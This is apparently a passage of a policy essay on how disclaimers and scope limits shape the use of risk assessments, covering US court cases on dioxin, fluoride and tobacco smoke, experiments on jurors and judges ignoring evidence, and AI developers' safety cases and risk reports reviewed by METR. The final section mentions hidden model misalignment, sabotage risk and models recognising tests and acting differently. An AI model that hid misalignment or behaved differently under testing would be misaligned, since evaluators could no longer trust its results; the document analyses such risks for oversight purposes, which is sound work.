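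The listing nevertheless had consequences under other agencies' rules. At the time of the dispute over dioxin described below, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration required chemical manufacturers to treat a listing in the report, or in an IARC monograph, as establishing that a substance was a carcinogen or potential carcinogen. They then had to include the danger in the information they gave employers and workers. The agency's current rules still require safety data sheets to state whether either publication lists the chemical.

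In 2001 the Department of Health and Human Services reclassified dioxin from a reasonably anticipated carcinogen to a known one. Brevet, a maker of medical products from a plastic that releases dioxin when it burns, sued with Jim Tozzi, a former federal official. The department argued that its report merely provided information and that the courts could not review it.

In *Tozzi v. HHS* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, disagreed. It held that Brevet could sue because the new classification would encourage hospitals and local governments to stop buying its plastic, and that courts could review the listing because it triggered duties under federal and state rules. But Brevet lost on the science. The department's criteria called for evidence from studies in humans, and the judges accepted the department's view that this could include evidence of how dioxin acts in human tissue,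 not only counts of cancer cases.

Other agencies had attached legal duties to the list, which gave the people it harmed a way to challenge it in court. IARC's classifications can't be challenged this way in the United States, because American administrative law covers only federal agencies. Sellers of glyphosate could challenge California's use of IARC's classification, but not the classification itself. Legislatures can also attach legal duties to other documents, including the risk documents that some AI statutes require.

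### What the fluoride review found

The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* (2024) became important because a judge insisted on seeing it, although no statute gave it automatic effect. Many American water systems add fluoride to prevent tooth decay, and the US Public Health Service recommends a concentration of 0.7 milligrams per litre. The NTP reviewed 72 studies of fluoride exposure and children's IQ. It rated 19 of them high quality, and 18 of those found lower IQs where estimated exposure was higher. None of the 72 studies took place in the United States.

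The NTP concluded with moderate confidence, the second highest of its four levels, that higher fluoride exposures are consistently associated with lower IQ in children. It gave drinking water with more than 1.5 mg/L as an example of higher exposure. The NTP took this number from a World Health Organization guideline meant to prevent damage to teeth and bones because it was a convenient marker. It does not mark the point where harm begins, so the finding does not imply that 1.4 mg/L is safe.

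Under the heading "What This Monograph Does Not Do", a page near the front states that the National Toxicology Program (NTP) did not address whether fluoride added to water at 0.7 mg/L by itself has a measurable effect on IQ. The NTP also did not estimate how many IQ points children lose for a given increase in exposure, or weigh the harm against the benefits for teeth. Its web page on the review, *Fluoride Exposure*, adds that the data were insufficient to determine whether 0.7 mg/L lowers IQ, and that an association does not prove cause and effect. The page also states that the monograph may provide important information to agencies that set fluoride standards.

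The National Toxicology Program (NTP) originally planned to decide whether fluoride is a hazard to the developing brain. An earlier draft called it a "presumed" hazard. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed two drafts and found that the second fell short of "a clear and convincing argument" for its assessments. The NTP replied that it had removed the hazard assessment and added "State of the Science" to the title. The final version describes the evidence and rates confidence in it, but makes no formal hazard finding.

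### From 1.5 to 0.7 milligrams per litre

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone may petition the EPA to regulate a chemical. If the agency refuses, the petitioner can ask a federal court to decide for itself whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. In 2016, Food & Water Watch and other groups petitioned the EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water. The EPA refused, and the groups sued. After a trial in 2020, Judge Edward Chen put the case on hold to wait for more research, including the National Toxicology Program's monograph on fluoride. He held a second trial in 2024.

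In *Food & Water Watch, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Judge Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children. According to Law360's *Fluoride Ruling Charts Path To Bypass EPA Risk Evaluations* (2024), the particular concern was for children whose mothers drink fluoridated water while pregnant.

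Chen used a standard toxicology method that does not require a study showing harm at exactly 0.7 mg/L. The method divides a dose at which there is good evidence of harm by the dose people actually receive, which gives the margin of exposure. A risk assessor then asks whether the margin is large enough to cover what the studies leave uncertain, such as how much more sensitive some people are than others. The EPA's usual minimum for differences in sensitivity is a factor of 10.

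Chen took 4 mg/L as the hazard level for fluoride in water. That is 5.7 times the 0.7 mg/L in fluoridated water, so the water failed to meet a tenfold margin, which would allow only 0.4 mg/L. He thought a margin of 100 more appropriate, because 4 mg/L was the lowest dose at which studies had observed harm rather than a dose they had found harmless.

Chen also compared fluoride levels in pregnant women's urine. Legal Newsline's *SF fed judge overstepped in ordering EPA to review fluoride water limits* reports a loss of one IQ point at 0.28 mg/L, compared with American levels of 0.8 mg/L at the median and 1.89 mg/L with greater exposure.

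| Hazard level | Exposure | Margin of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mg/L in water | 0.7 mg/L in water | 5.7 |
| 0.28 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L in urine | 0.35 |
| 0.28 mg/L in urine | 1.89 mg/L in urine | 0.15 |

A margin below 1 means exposure already exceeds the hazard level. Legal Newsline credits the 0.28 figure to the NTP, but the monograph contains no estimate of IQ points lost. The figure comes from an analysis of three groups of mothers and children by Philippe Grandjean, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, and his colleagues. It is the cautious end of their range, and their central estimate of 0.45 mg/L would give a margin of 0.56 at the median, still below 1.

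The urine comparison is weaker evidence about fluoridation than the water comparison, although it looks more alarming. Urine contains fluoride from every source, including toothpaste and black tea, so a high level does not show how much came from fluoridated water or how far it would fall if a city stopped adding fluoride. The water comparison is more direct, but its outcome depends on the safety factor. Water at 0.7 mg/L would pass if the law required a factor of 5 but fail if it required a factor of 6. A factor of 10 is a reasonable convention for protecting sensitive people, but it does not measure harm at 0.7 mg/L.

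Chen acknowledged that his finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health", as quoted in The National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*. He found a risk large enough that the EPA had to respond, but he left the choice of response to the agency.

Chen's conclusion is compatible with the NTP's statement about 0.7 mg/L, because the NTP described what studies had shown at low doses, while he applied a rule for deciding what to do when studies show little. Similarly, if engineers know that a bridge collapses under 40 tonnes but have no data on what happens at 7, they can truthfully report that the evidence at 7 tonnes is insufficient, and an official who requires a tenfold margin can still limit traffic to 4 tonnes.

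A better objection to Judge Chen's use of the monograph is that he drew a conclusion the NTP had withdrawn. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Fluoridation on Trial*, Chen found a "well-supported point of departure" in the NTP's findings, but the NTP had removed its own hazard assessment after the National Academies criticised it. He did have other grounds for his conclusion, since the EPA's own expert agreed that fluoride is hazardous at some level of exposure.

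The National Academies had also wanted a much stronger disclaimer. The American Fluoridation Society (2024), which supports fluoridation, quotes them as advising the NTP to make clear that no one could use the monograph "to draw any conclusions" about exposures typical of fluoridated water. Read literally, that wording would have ruled out Chen's use of the monograph. The NTP instead described what it had not studied, which left readers free to combine its findings with other evidence. Even the stronger wording would not have bound a judge, but it would have given the EPA's lawyers a better argument.

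The monograph bears more directly on the EPA's enforceable limit for fluoride in drinking water, which is 4.0 mg/L, well above the NTP's example of higher exposure. As of April 2020, community water systems with at least 1.5 mg/L of natural fluoride served about 1.9 million Americans. The NTP's main finding applies to these people without extrapolation to lower doses. However, the plaintiffs had asked the court about the fluoride that utilities add, not about the limit.

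### The appeal and the EPA's new review

The EPA appealed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and continued the appeal under the Trump administration. Its objections were legal, and it did not ask the appeals court to re-examine Chen's scientific findings. Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling* quotes the agency's objection that it would have to regulate with a record "insufficient to satisfy" the statute's scientific standards. The EPA also argued that Chen had stopped being neutral when he set out to collect evidence that he, not the parties, considered necessary.

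On 21 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit accepted the second argument and threw out the order in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The judges explained that courts should normally decide cases on the evidence the parties choose to present. Both sides had agreed not to present the monograph at the first trial, and both later asked Chen to rule on that trial's record alone. He refused and insisted on seeing the monograph. The appeals court called this "commandeering the case" and told him to decide again from the first trial's record.

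The monograph was thus excluded from the case for a reason unrelated to its disclaimers. The same rule would have excluded a study without disclaimers, and would have admitted this one if either side had offered it at the first trial. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that the appeals court did not decide whether 0.7 mg/L is an unreasonable risk. Chen could reach the same conclusion, because the first record includes some of the Canadian and Mexican research that the NTP later reviewed. He must also reconsider whether the plaintiffs have a right to sue.

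The plaintiffs have asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence Chen may consider on that last question. They told the Supreme Court in their *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the answer could affect whether they sought its review. Justice Elena Kagan extended their filing deadline to 18 October 2026, according to the Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

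While fighting the order, the EPA began its own fluoride review under a different statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act. The next review was not due until 2030, but the agency brought it forward. It published a plan in January 2026 and, in August, a protocol for estimating the doses at which fluoride harms children's brains and teeth. In its August announcement, the EPA (2026) promised not to prejudge the outcome. As of early December, the agency still listed the protocol as its latest step on its web page *Fluoride in Drinking Water*, so it has not yet taken a position on whether 0.7 mg/L is harmful.

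These documents have disclaimers too. EPA's *Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment* (2026) is "for informational purposes only" and does not represent an "agency determination or policy". The January plan, EPA's *Preliminary Assessment Plan and Literature Survey* (2026), has a similar notice, written for a draft. Yet the August announcement says the final assessment will inform possible changes to federal drinking water rules and help states and towns decide whether to add fluoride.

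EPA's fact sheet for the January plan, *Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2026), cites published assessments in listing effects on childhood brain development among "two known harmful health effects". That is more definite than the NTP's final monograph, which described an association and made no hazard finding. In template letters for dentists to send to the EPA, the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry objected that the plan treats the danger as "well-established" on the NTP's authority. The objection is partly right, because calling the harm "known" treats as settled a question about cause that the NTP left open. But the NTP's finding about high exposures is good reason to study the effect, and the review is meant to find out what dose matters.

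### Influence that no court could review

In the early 1990s the EPA assessed the dangers of secondhand tobacco smoke. It classified the smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. Congress had authorised this research in a 1986 act on indoor air, which stated that it gave the agency no power to regulate, so the assessment itself imposed no legal requirements.

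State and local governments cited the EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke when they restricted smoking in workplaces and public buildings, and private employers used it to justify their own bans. Tobacco growers and cigarette manufacturers sued the EPA in North Carolina. In 1998 a federal judge there ruled for them, finding that the agency had left industry representatives out of a required advisory group, used evidence selectively, and reached its conclusion before completing the research. He struck down the main parts of the assessment.

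The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned his ruling in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (2002) without deciding whether his criticisms were correct. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the companies could challenge only a final agency action, which must complete the agency's decision-making and must also determine someone's rights or duties, or have other legal consequences. The companies argued that the assessment had such effects because so many governments and businesses had acted on it. The judges answered that those governments and businesses had made their own decisions, which the EPA had influenced through persuasion rather than compulsion.

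The dioxin case had a different outcome from the smoking case because other rules imposed duties based on dioxin's listing. In both cases, a federal agency had classified a substance as a known human carcinogen, and the classification influenced people who were free to ignore it. That influence helped Brevet show that the dioxin listing had injured it. But such influence was not enough to make the EPA's smoking assessment a final action, because no law required anyone to do anything once the agency had classified the smoke.

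The Fourth Circuit's position is sensible in one respect. If influence alone were enough to justify a lawsuit, any company could sue over any federal research that hurt its sales, and agencies might publish less. The drawback is that people harmed by an influential but flawed study cannot get a court to correct it. The EPA's main conclusion held up, since in 2006 the US Surgeon General reviewed a larger body of evidence and also concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. But the Fourth Circuit would still have dismissed the case if the EPA had been wrong.

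### When an agency contradicts its own disclaimer

If courts will not review documents that lack legal effect, an agency has an incentive to state that its documents have none. The EPA tried this in 1998 with guidance on air pollution permits. Existing rules required regular monitoring of emissions where a pollution standard did not already provide for it. The EPA used the guidance to tell state officials to check whether the monitoring in existing standards was good enough and to require more where it was not. The last paragraph stated that the document was intended solely as guidance, was not final agency action and created no enforceable rights.

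Power companies and industry groups challenged EPA guidance on state permits in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), before the same Washington appeals court that later decided the dioxin case. The judges called the guidance's closing disclaimer boilerplate that the EPA had been adding to its guidance documents since 1991. They based their decision on the rest of the text and how officials used it. The guidance was full of commands, and EPA regional officials treated it as settled policy when they reviewed state permits. States and companies had good reason to expect the EPA to object to permits that did not comply. The court concluded that the EPA had in practice changed its rules without the public notice and comment that the law requires, and set aside the entire guidance.

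Courts give a disclaimer more weight when the agency acts consistently with it. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court considered EPA guidance on permits for surface coal mines. The EPA stated throughout the document that it was not binding, and the document lacked the commands that had filled the earlier guidance. State officials and permit applicants were legally free to ignore it. The court ruled that the mining companies could not challenge the guidance yet, but that a company could do so later if the EPA used the guidance's reasoning to deny it a permit.

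In court, a disclaimer therefore serves mainly as evidence for an agency's claim that a document binds nobody. Judges reject that claim when the agency's conduct contradicts it. When they accept it, they do not review the document, but anyone may still rely on it. A true disclaimer is most likely to benefit the agency and its authors, who avoid a lawsuit. It does much less for a business or town that suffers when others act on the study.

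How long an assessment is protected from legal challenge depends on who uses it. If the EPA bases a new drinking water limit on its fluoride assessment, opponents can challenge both the limit and the science behind it in court. States and towns do not have to wait for the EPA to set a limit. Utah and Florida have already banned fluoridation, according to *Oral Fluoride and Community Water Fluoridation Access Among Children* (2026). If a town council votes to stop adding fluoride after reading the EPA's finished assessment, dentists who think the assessment is wrong can argue with the council, but under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning they could not sue the EPA over it.

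## Experiments on whether people can disregard information

To comply with a disclaimer, readers must avoid drawing a certain conclusion from numbers they have already seen. A town councillor or an NRC engineer might sincerely try to do this and still fail. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with mock trials, because real judges often have to tell jurors to ignore something they have just heard, such as an illegal recording. In a typical experiment, all participants read about the same case. Some also see inadmissible evidence, and some of those are told to ignore it. If the instruction works perfectly, their verdicts match those of people who never saw the evidence.

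### Why the reason for ignoring evidence matters

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it supported, and an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. They described the remaining effect as "small" but "quite robust", as quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025).

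The size of the remaining effect depended on the judge's explanation. According to Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007), in *Criminological Highlights*, jurors were least likely to comply when the judge gave no reason, cited an unexplained technicality or said only that the evidence was illegally obtained. They were more likely to comply when the judge called the evidence unreliable, irrelevant or hearsay. Steblay's team concluded that jurors "resist giving up evidence that they believe is probative".

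A 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers shows how large the difference can be. College students read about a murder case with weak evidence. Some also learned of a recorded phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself:

| What students learned about the recording | Share who voted guilty |
|---|---|
| nothing | 24% |
| the judge allowed it | 79% |
| the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
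| the judge excluded it because it was inaudible | 24% |

The recording raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points when nothing was wrong with it, by 31 points when it was made without a warrant, and not at all when the sound was bad. The students were therefore able to ignore the recording. When the only problem was the missing warrant, many probably didn't want to, since an illegal recording can still be good evidence of guilt.

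But even discredited information can affect people's judgments. In another experiment, students heard an unflattering story about a teaching assistant and then rated how nice she was on a scale of one to ten. The average was 9.33 without the story and 6.58 with it. When the storyteller said she shouldn't have mentioned it, the average was only 6.71. When she said she had been thinking of someone else, the average was 8.09, which reversed just over half of the drop.

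One explanation is that people draw conclusions from information and keep them after they stop believing the information itself. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fakes and gave them invented scores. The researchers later admitted that every note was fake, but students with high scores still expected to do well on a real version of the test. One student had decided that she was good at the task because she enjoyed Sylvia Plath's poetry.

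These results suggest that readers take some disclaimers more seriously than others. A notice that denies liability gives them no reason to doubt any particular estimate. The 1979 criticism of the Reactor Safety Study gave them a reason because it concerned the quality of the estimates. But Harold Lewis's group couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so the estimates were more like a recording with poor sound than an inaudible one. By then, NRC staff had also spent three years drawing further conclusions from them.

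### Conflicting results and limited permissions

Sklansky (2013), a law professor, thinks that lawyers and psychologists have been too pessimistic about instructions to jurors. He points out that a juror who can't forget a fact may still be able to leave it out of an argument, as judges and lawyers do all the time. An instruction can also be worth giving even if it only reduces the effect of the evidence, because trials are imperfect.

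Sklansky lists 33 experiments on mock jurors, and their results conflict. A 1959 experiment used only 30 juries, split among three versions of a trial. Juries awarded an injured passenger an average of $33,000 if the driver had no insurance, $37,000 if he had some, and $46,000 if he had some and the judge told them to ignore it. In a 2008 experiment, jurors followed a detailed instruction but not a brief one. In a 1995 experiment, jurors ignored a defendant's past conviction only when the judge did not explain the legal reason for excluding it. Researchers have replicated almost none of the specific findings. Sklansky concludes that instructions often work if judges give them sensibly.

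His list is less encouraging about the instructions most like Samuel Chilk's 1979 orders to the NRC staff, which limited what they could use the study's probabilities for but did not tell them to ignore the numbers. Judges give similar instructions when they let jurors consider a past conviction in deciding whether a witness is truthful, but not whether the defendant is guilty. Seven of the 33 experiments tested limits of this kind on past convictions or similar evidence, and the instruction failed in all seven. In four others, jurors were told to consider the evidence on each of several charges separately. The instruction had no effect in two of these, worked partly in one and reduced convictions in one. The seven failures may have more to do with criminal records, which are hard to ignore, than with limited permissions in general. Still, it seems harder to use a fact for only one purpose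 than not to use it at all.

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four ways to strengthen the instruction in a murder case where the jurors learned of an old conviction: the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it, the judge explained why old convictions matter less, the jurors promised in advance to ignore inadmissible evidence, and the jurors gave advice for future jurors. In a first study of 322 people, only the combination of all four had a significant effect. But the researchers tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the additions did anything, there would be about a 54 percent chance of at least one significant result.

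Their second study, of 624 people, found no significant difference among its four groups overall. Jurors who got the full package convicted less often than those who got only the ordinary instruction, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.049). Sandberg and colleagues report that the latter group was 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is a ratio of odds. If 40 percent convict with the package, that ratio implies about 49 percent without it. More seriously, the old conviction had no measurable effect on verdicts, so the package had no bias to correct. It may instead have made jurors more lenient, since it included a lawyer's argument that the prosecution's case was weak.

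### What judges could and could not set aside

Regulators have more training than jurors and more practice in following rules about evidence, so judges may be a better comparison. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reported experiments on 265 American judges at five training conferences. The judges decided short written cases, and the researchers varied whether each case included information the judges were not supposed to use.

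One case tested anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand when estimating an uncertain quantity, and then to adjust too little. The number doesn't have to be plausible. In an earlier experiment, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after researchers asked whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit. The judges had to set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm. Some first learned how much he had demanded in failed settlement talks, along with a reminder that such talks are not admissible evidence. The researchers tested a low and a high demand separately, each with its own comparison group:

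| Settlement demand | Number of judges | Average award | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| none mentioned | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| none mentioned | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

The low demand cut the average award by more than half, and the high demand nearly tripled it, even though judges were supposed to ignore the demands. Medians better reflect the typical judge's award, because a few huge awards can distort an average. The median fell by 17 percent with the low demand and rose by 43 percent with the high one, which are still large changes.

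Judges also had trouble ignoring information that they had excluded. In a contract case, some judges heard a recording in which the plaintiff admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over. Of the judges who excluded the recording as confidential, 29 percent ruled for him, compared with 56 percent of judges who had never heard of it. In a sexual assault case, 20 percent of the judges who excluded evidence of the woman's sexual history convicted the defendant, compared with 49 percent of judges who never saw that evidence.

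The judges were much better at disregarding information in two other cases. When they had to decide whether the police had good enough grounds to search a car, 28 percent said yes after learning that the search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon, and 24 percent said yes without knowing the outcome. In a robbery case, 21 percent convicted after excluding a detailed confession that the police had obtained illegally, and 18 percent convicted without having seen it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. If the true difference had been 10 percentage points, they would have had only about a 20 to 25 percent chance of detecting it.

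Wistrich and colleagues speculate that review by a higher court may explain the pattern, but say this needs more data. Appeals courts often look closely at decisions about searches and criminal convictions, but rarely overturn a damages award or an acquittal. Judges may also have a rule of thumb for common situations, such as refusing a search when a police officer only claims to have smelled drugs. If so, the outcome of the search would hardly affect their rulings.

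### From courtrooms to agencies

None of these experiments tested regulators, who work in groups, take months over a decision, write down their reasons and often face review. Some of these conditions should help regulators disregard information. In one experiment on Sklansky's list, mock jurors who deliberated together completely ignored inadmissible police testimony, while those who decided alone ignored it only in part. In another, however, deliberation strengthened the influence of a past conviction. If Wistrich and colleagues are right about appeals, regulators will probably be most careful in decisions that a court is likely to examine. They would have less reason to be careful in a letter to Congress or a scientific assessment that no one can challenge in court.

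The mock jurors usually got their instruction soon after the evidence, while Chilk's came more than three years after the final Reactor Safety Study. The longer delay could have made the study's numbers easier to disregard, because staff had time to check them against other evidence, or harder, because staff had time to build other work on them.

How much other evidence people have probably matters more. In a 1973 experiment, an inadmissible recording swayed jurors when the rest of the evidence was weak, and telling them to ignore it didn't help. When the rest of the evidence was strong, the recording made no difference. Regulators who turn to a risk study for the frequency of rare accidents are usually in the same position as the jurors with weak evidence, because they have few accidents to count.

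The experiments also don't address the possibility that a disclaimer may never reach the person who uses the number. Every juror in these studies who was supposed to get the instruction got it, but a reader who never sees a disclaimer can't follow it, even with perfect self-control. In the reactor cases, both the NRC and the industry's trade association sometimes passed on results without the limitations, though those cases don't show how often this happens.

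### Unable to ignore a number, or unwilling

People may keep using a number because they can't put it out of mind, or because they have decided it is the best one they have. The settlement experiment is good evidence of the first cause. A judge who deliberately used the demand would need some reason to think that a teacher deserved less than other judges would give him because he had asked for $175,000, and that a teacher with the same injury deserved more because he had asked for $10 million. Wistrich and colleagues find that hard to believe, although a judge could infer something from a demand about how badly the plaintiff thinks he was hurt. The recording experiment suggests the second cause, since students ignored the recording once they had a reason to think it was worthless.

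The two causes should also leave different traces in an agency's records. Anchoring pulls an estimate part of the way towards a number. On a logarithmic scale, the median awards moved about one seventh of the way from the comparison group's figure to the demand. If an engineer would otherwise have estimated the frequency of core melts at 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, but had read the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a pull of the same strength would lower the estimate to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. A reader could not detect the influence from the calculation.

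The NRC's records often show staff using the study's numbers deliberately. When staff assessed the loss of direct current power, they divided their own estimate by the study's exact total and said so. Dell Bunch defended this kind of choice when he called the study's numbers the best available. Anchoring may have affected other judgements, such as the staff's sense that severe accidents were very unlikely, but the records can't show whether it did.

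A stronger warning that explains what is wrong with the number might discourage deliberate use, but staff who still need an estimate will look for a replacement. Newer risk studies eventually gave the NRC one. The remedy for anchoring is to keep the number away from whoever makes the decision. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and another decide the case. An agency could similarly ask engineers who had not read a disputed study to make their own estimate first. That would have been difficult at the NRC in 1979, because anyone who knew enough about reactor accidents to make the estimate had almost certainly read the Reactor Safety Study.

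## What AI developers' risk reports and safety cases say about their limits

A government agency commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, but most public information about the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, comes from the companies that build them. These companies publish four main kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its frontier models. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results. A risk report assesses the severe risks from a company's models as of a certain date. A safety case argues that one system is safe enough in one setting.

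Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before an international summit in February 2025. A list from that month on the *Updates* page of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Buhl and colleagues point out that a company needs to do more than show it followed its framework to make a safety case. For example, if the framework allows the release of any model that can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the safety case must also explain why such models are safe enough.

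### When a claim leaves its setting

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model but do not claim that such a case "would be sufficient or sound". The table lists the parts of the safety case and what would happen to each if the developer later let anyone download the model.

| Part | In the sketch | After the model becomes downloadable |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | people use the model through the developer's servers with a free account, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff | no accounts and no monitoring |
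| Assumptions | the case allows for a year of better prompting and tools, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computation | anyone can train the model further, and the developer can't tell when the allowance has run out |
| Objective | the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 10⁻⁷ per year | unchanged |
| Argument | the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its dangerous abilities fall short of set red lines | true only until users add the missing abilities |
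| Evidence | test results, expert advice on the red lines, outside testers' reports and forecasts of improvement | the tests still describe the original model, but not modified copies |

The test results carry over best to the downloadable version because they concern the model itself, but the monitoring is part of the developer's service and does not carry over. A regulator who cited the safety case as proof that the downloadable version was safe enough would be wrong, even though nothing in the sketch forbids citing it. The scope of a safety case is part of its claim, unlike Chilk's restrictions on the Reactor Safety Study, so anyone who drops the scope makes a new claim that the evidence does not support.

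Even in its intended setting, the sketch's evidence falls well short of showing that the objective is met. Testing whether a model fails a set of dangerous tasks does not measure its yearly probability of killing 1,000 people. Someone has to judge that models below the red lines are almost harmless, and that judgement could be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the experts drew the red lines in the wrong place and that, if they did, a model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing that many deaths. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 10⁻⁶ per year, ten times the limit. A regulator responsible for the whole industry also has to add up the risks from every model. A hundred models that each just met the limit would have a combined risk of about 10⁻⁵ per year.

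### The limits in Anthropic's reports

METR published five reviews of four reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between October 2025 and November 2026. The kinds of disclaimer common on reactor studies fit these documents poorly. Unlike Rasmussen's team, Anthropic came close to judging whether the risk was acceptable. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

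Anthropic doesn't avoid recommending policy either. Its safety framework separates what the company plans to do alone from what it would like every developer to be required to do, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The nearest equivalent to Chilk's limit on weight comes from outside reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and noted that they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Those limits are a good reason not to base a decision mainly on their review, but the reviewers don't prohibit doing so.

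More often, the limits concern which models an assessment covers and when. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, as does the February 2026 report it examines. METR stated that its review therefore did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had already given to selected organisations. A regulator could cite the review in May 2026 as evidence about Opus 4.6, but not as evidence that Anthropic's newest model was safe.

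The February report was still changing when METR reviewed it, so METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) promised a further update if the final changes materially affected its opinions. Anyone who quotes METR on the February report therefore needs to check which version it was reviewing.

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) focused on the state of risk in early summer and on evidence available up to 20 August, ten weeks before METR published its review. Anthropic partly relaxed this date limit by arguing that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope. This makes the report more useful to a regulator, but someone must then check whether each new model is within that scope.

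In the public version of the pilot, Anthropic removed text that it thought would help people misuse AI, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed any public benefit. METR saw the full text and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The two reasons deserve different treatment because publishing the first kind of text could create the danger the report is meant to assess, whereas commercial secrecy mainly protects the company. A regulator could reasonably ask to see the commercially sensitive text in private.

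The commitments behind the reports can also change. Mowshowitz calls the framework a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the framework's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold may be sensible when the company learns more, but a statement that a model is below the threshold means little unless the reader knows which version applies.

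### Judgements in place of frequencies

In the August report, Anthropic argues its case on misalignment mostly with words such as "unlikely", not with calculated frequencies like those in a PRA. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of the report's eight main claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, but that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four weaker claims:

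| Grounds | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | somewhat unlikely |
| the particular training used for these models | somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment | unlikely |

Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that experience with earlier models puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 20 percent, and that each of the other three findings is three times as likely if the model is sound. Together they reduce the chance to about 1 percent. If the three overlap so much that they amount to a single piece of evidence, they reduce it only to about 8 percent. They might overlap if, for example, they all depended on models behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. Anthropic lists as a limitation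 that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Common mode failures pose much the same problem in reactor studies.

The conclusion depends heavily on this claim because Anthropic judges it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have hidden misalignment of this kind. A regulator who quotes the overall finding of low risk is therefore relying mainly on Anthropic's judgement that no such misalignment exists.

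### The August 2026 report and METR's review

Another section of the August report concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each new model is safe. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Luisa Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring by then.

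In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached that point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its main software. Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

METR had warned about a related problem in its review of the February report. METR thought that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully, and cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys. For the August report, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. This gave it far more to work with than Jurkovic and colleagues had for their October review of the misalignment section:

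| | October 2026: misalignment | November 2026: automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | a private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | could veto publication or redact any part | could redact non-public information |
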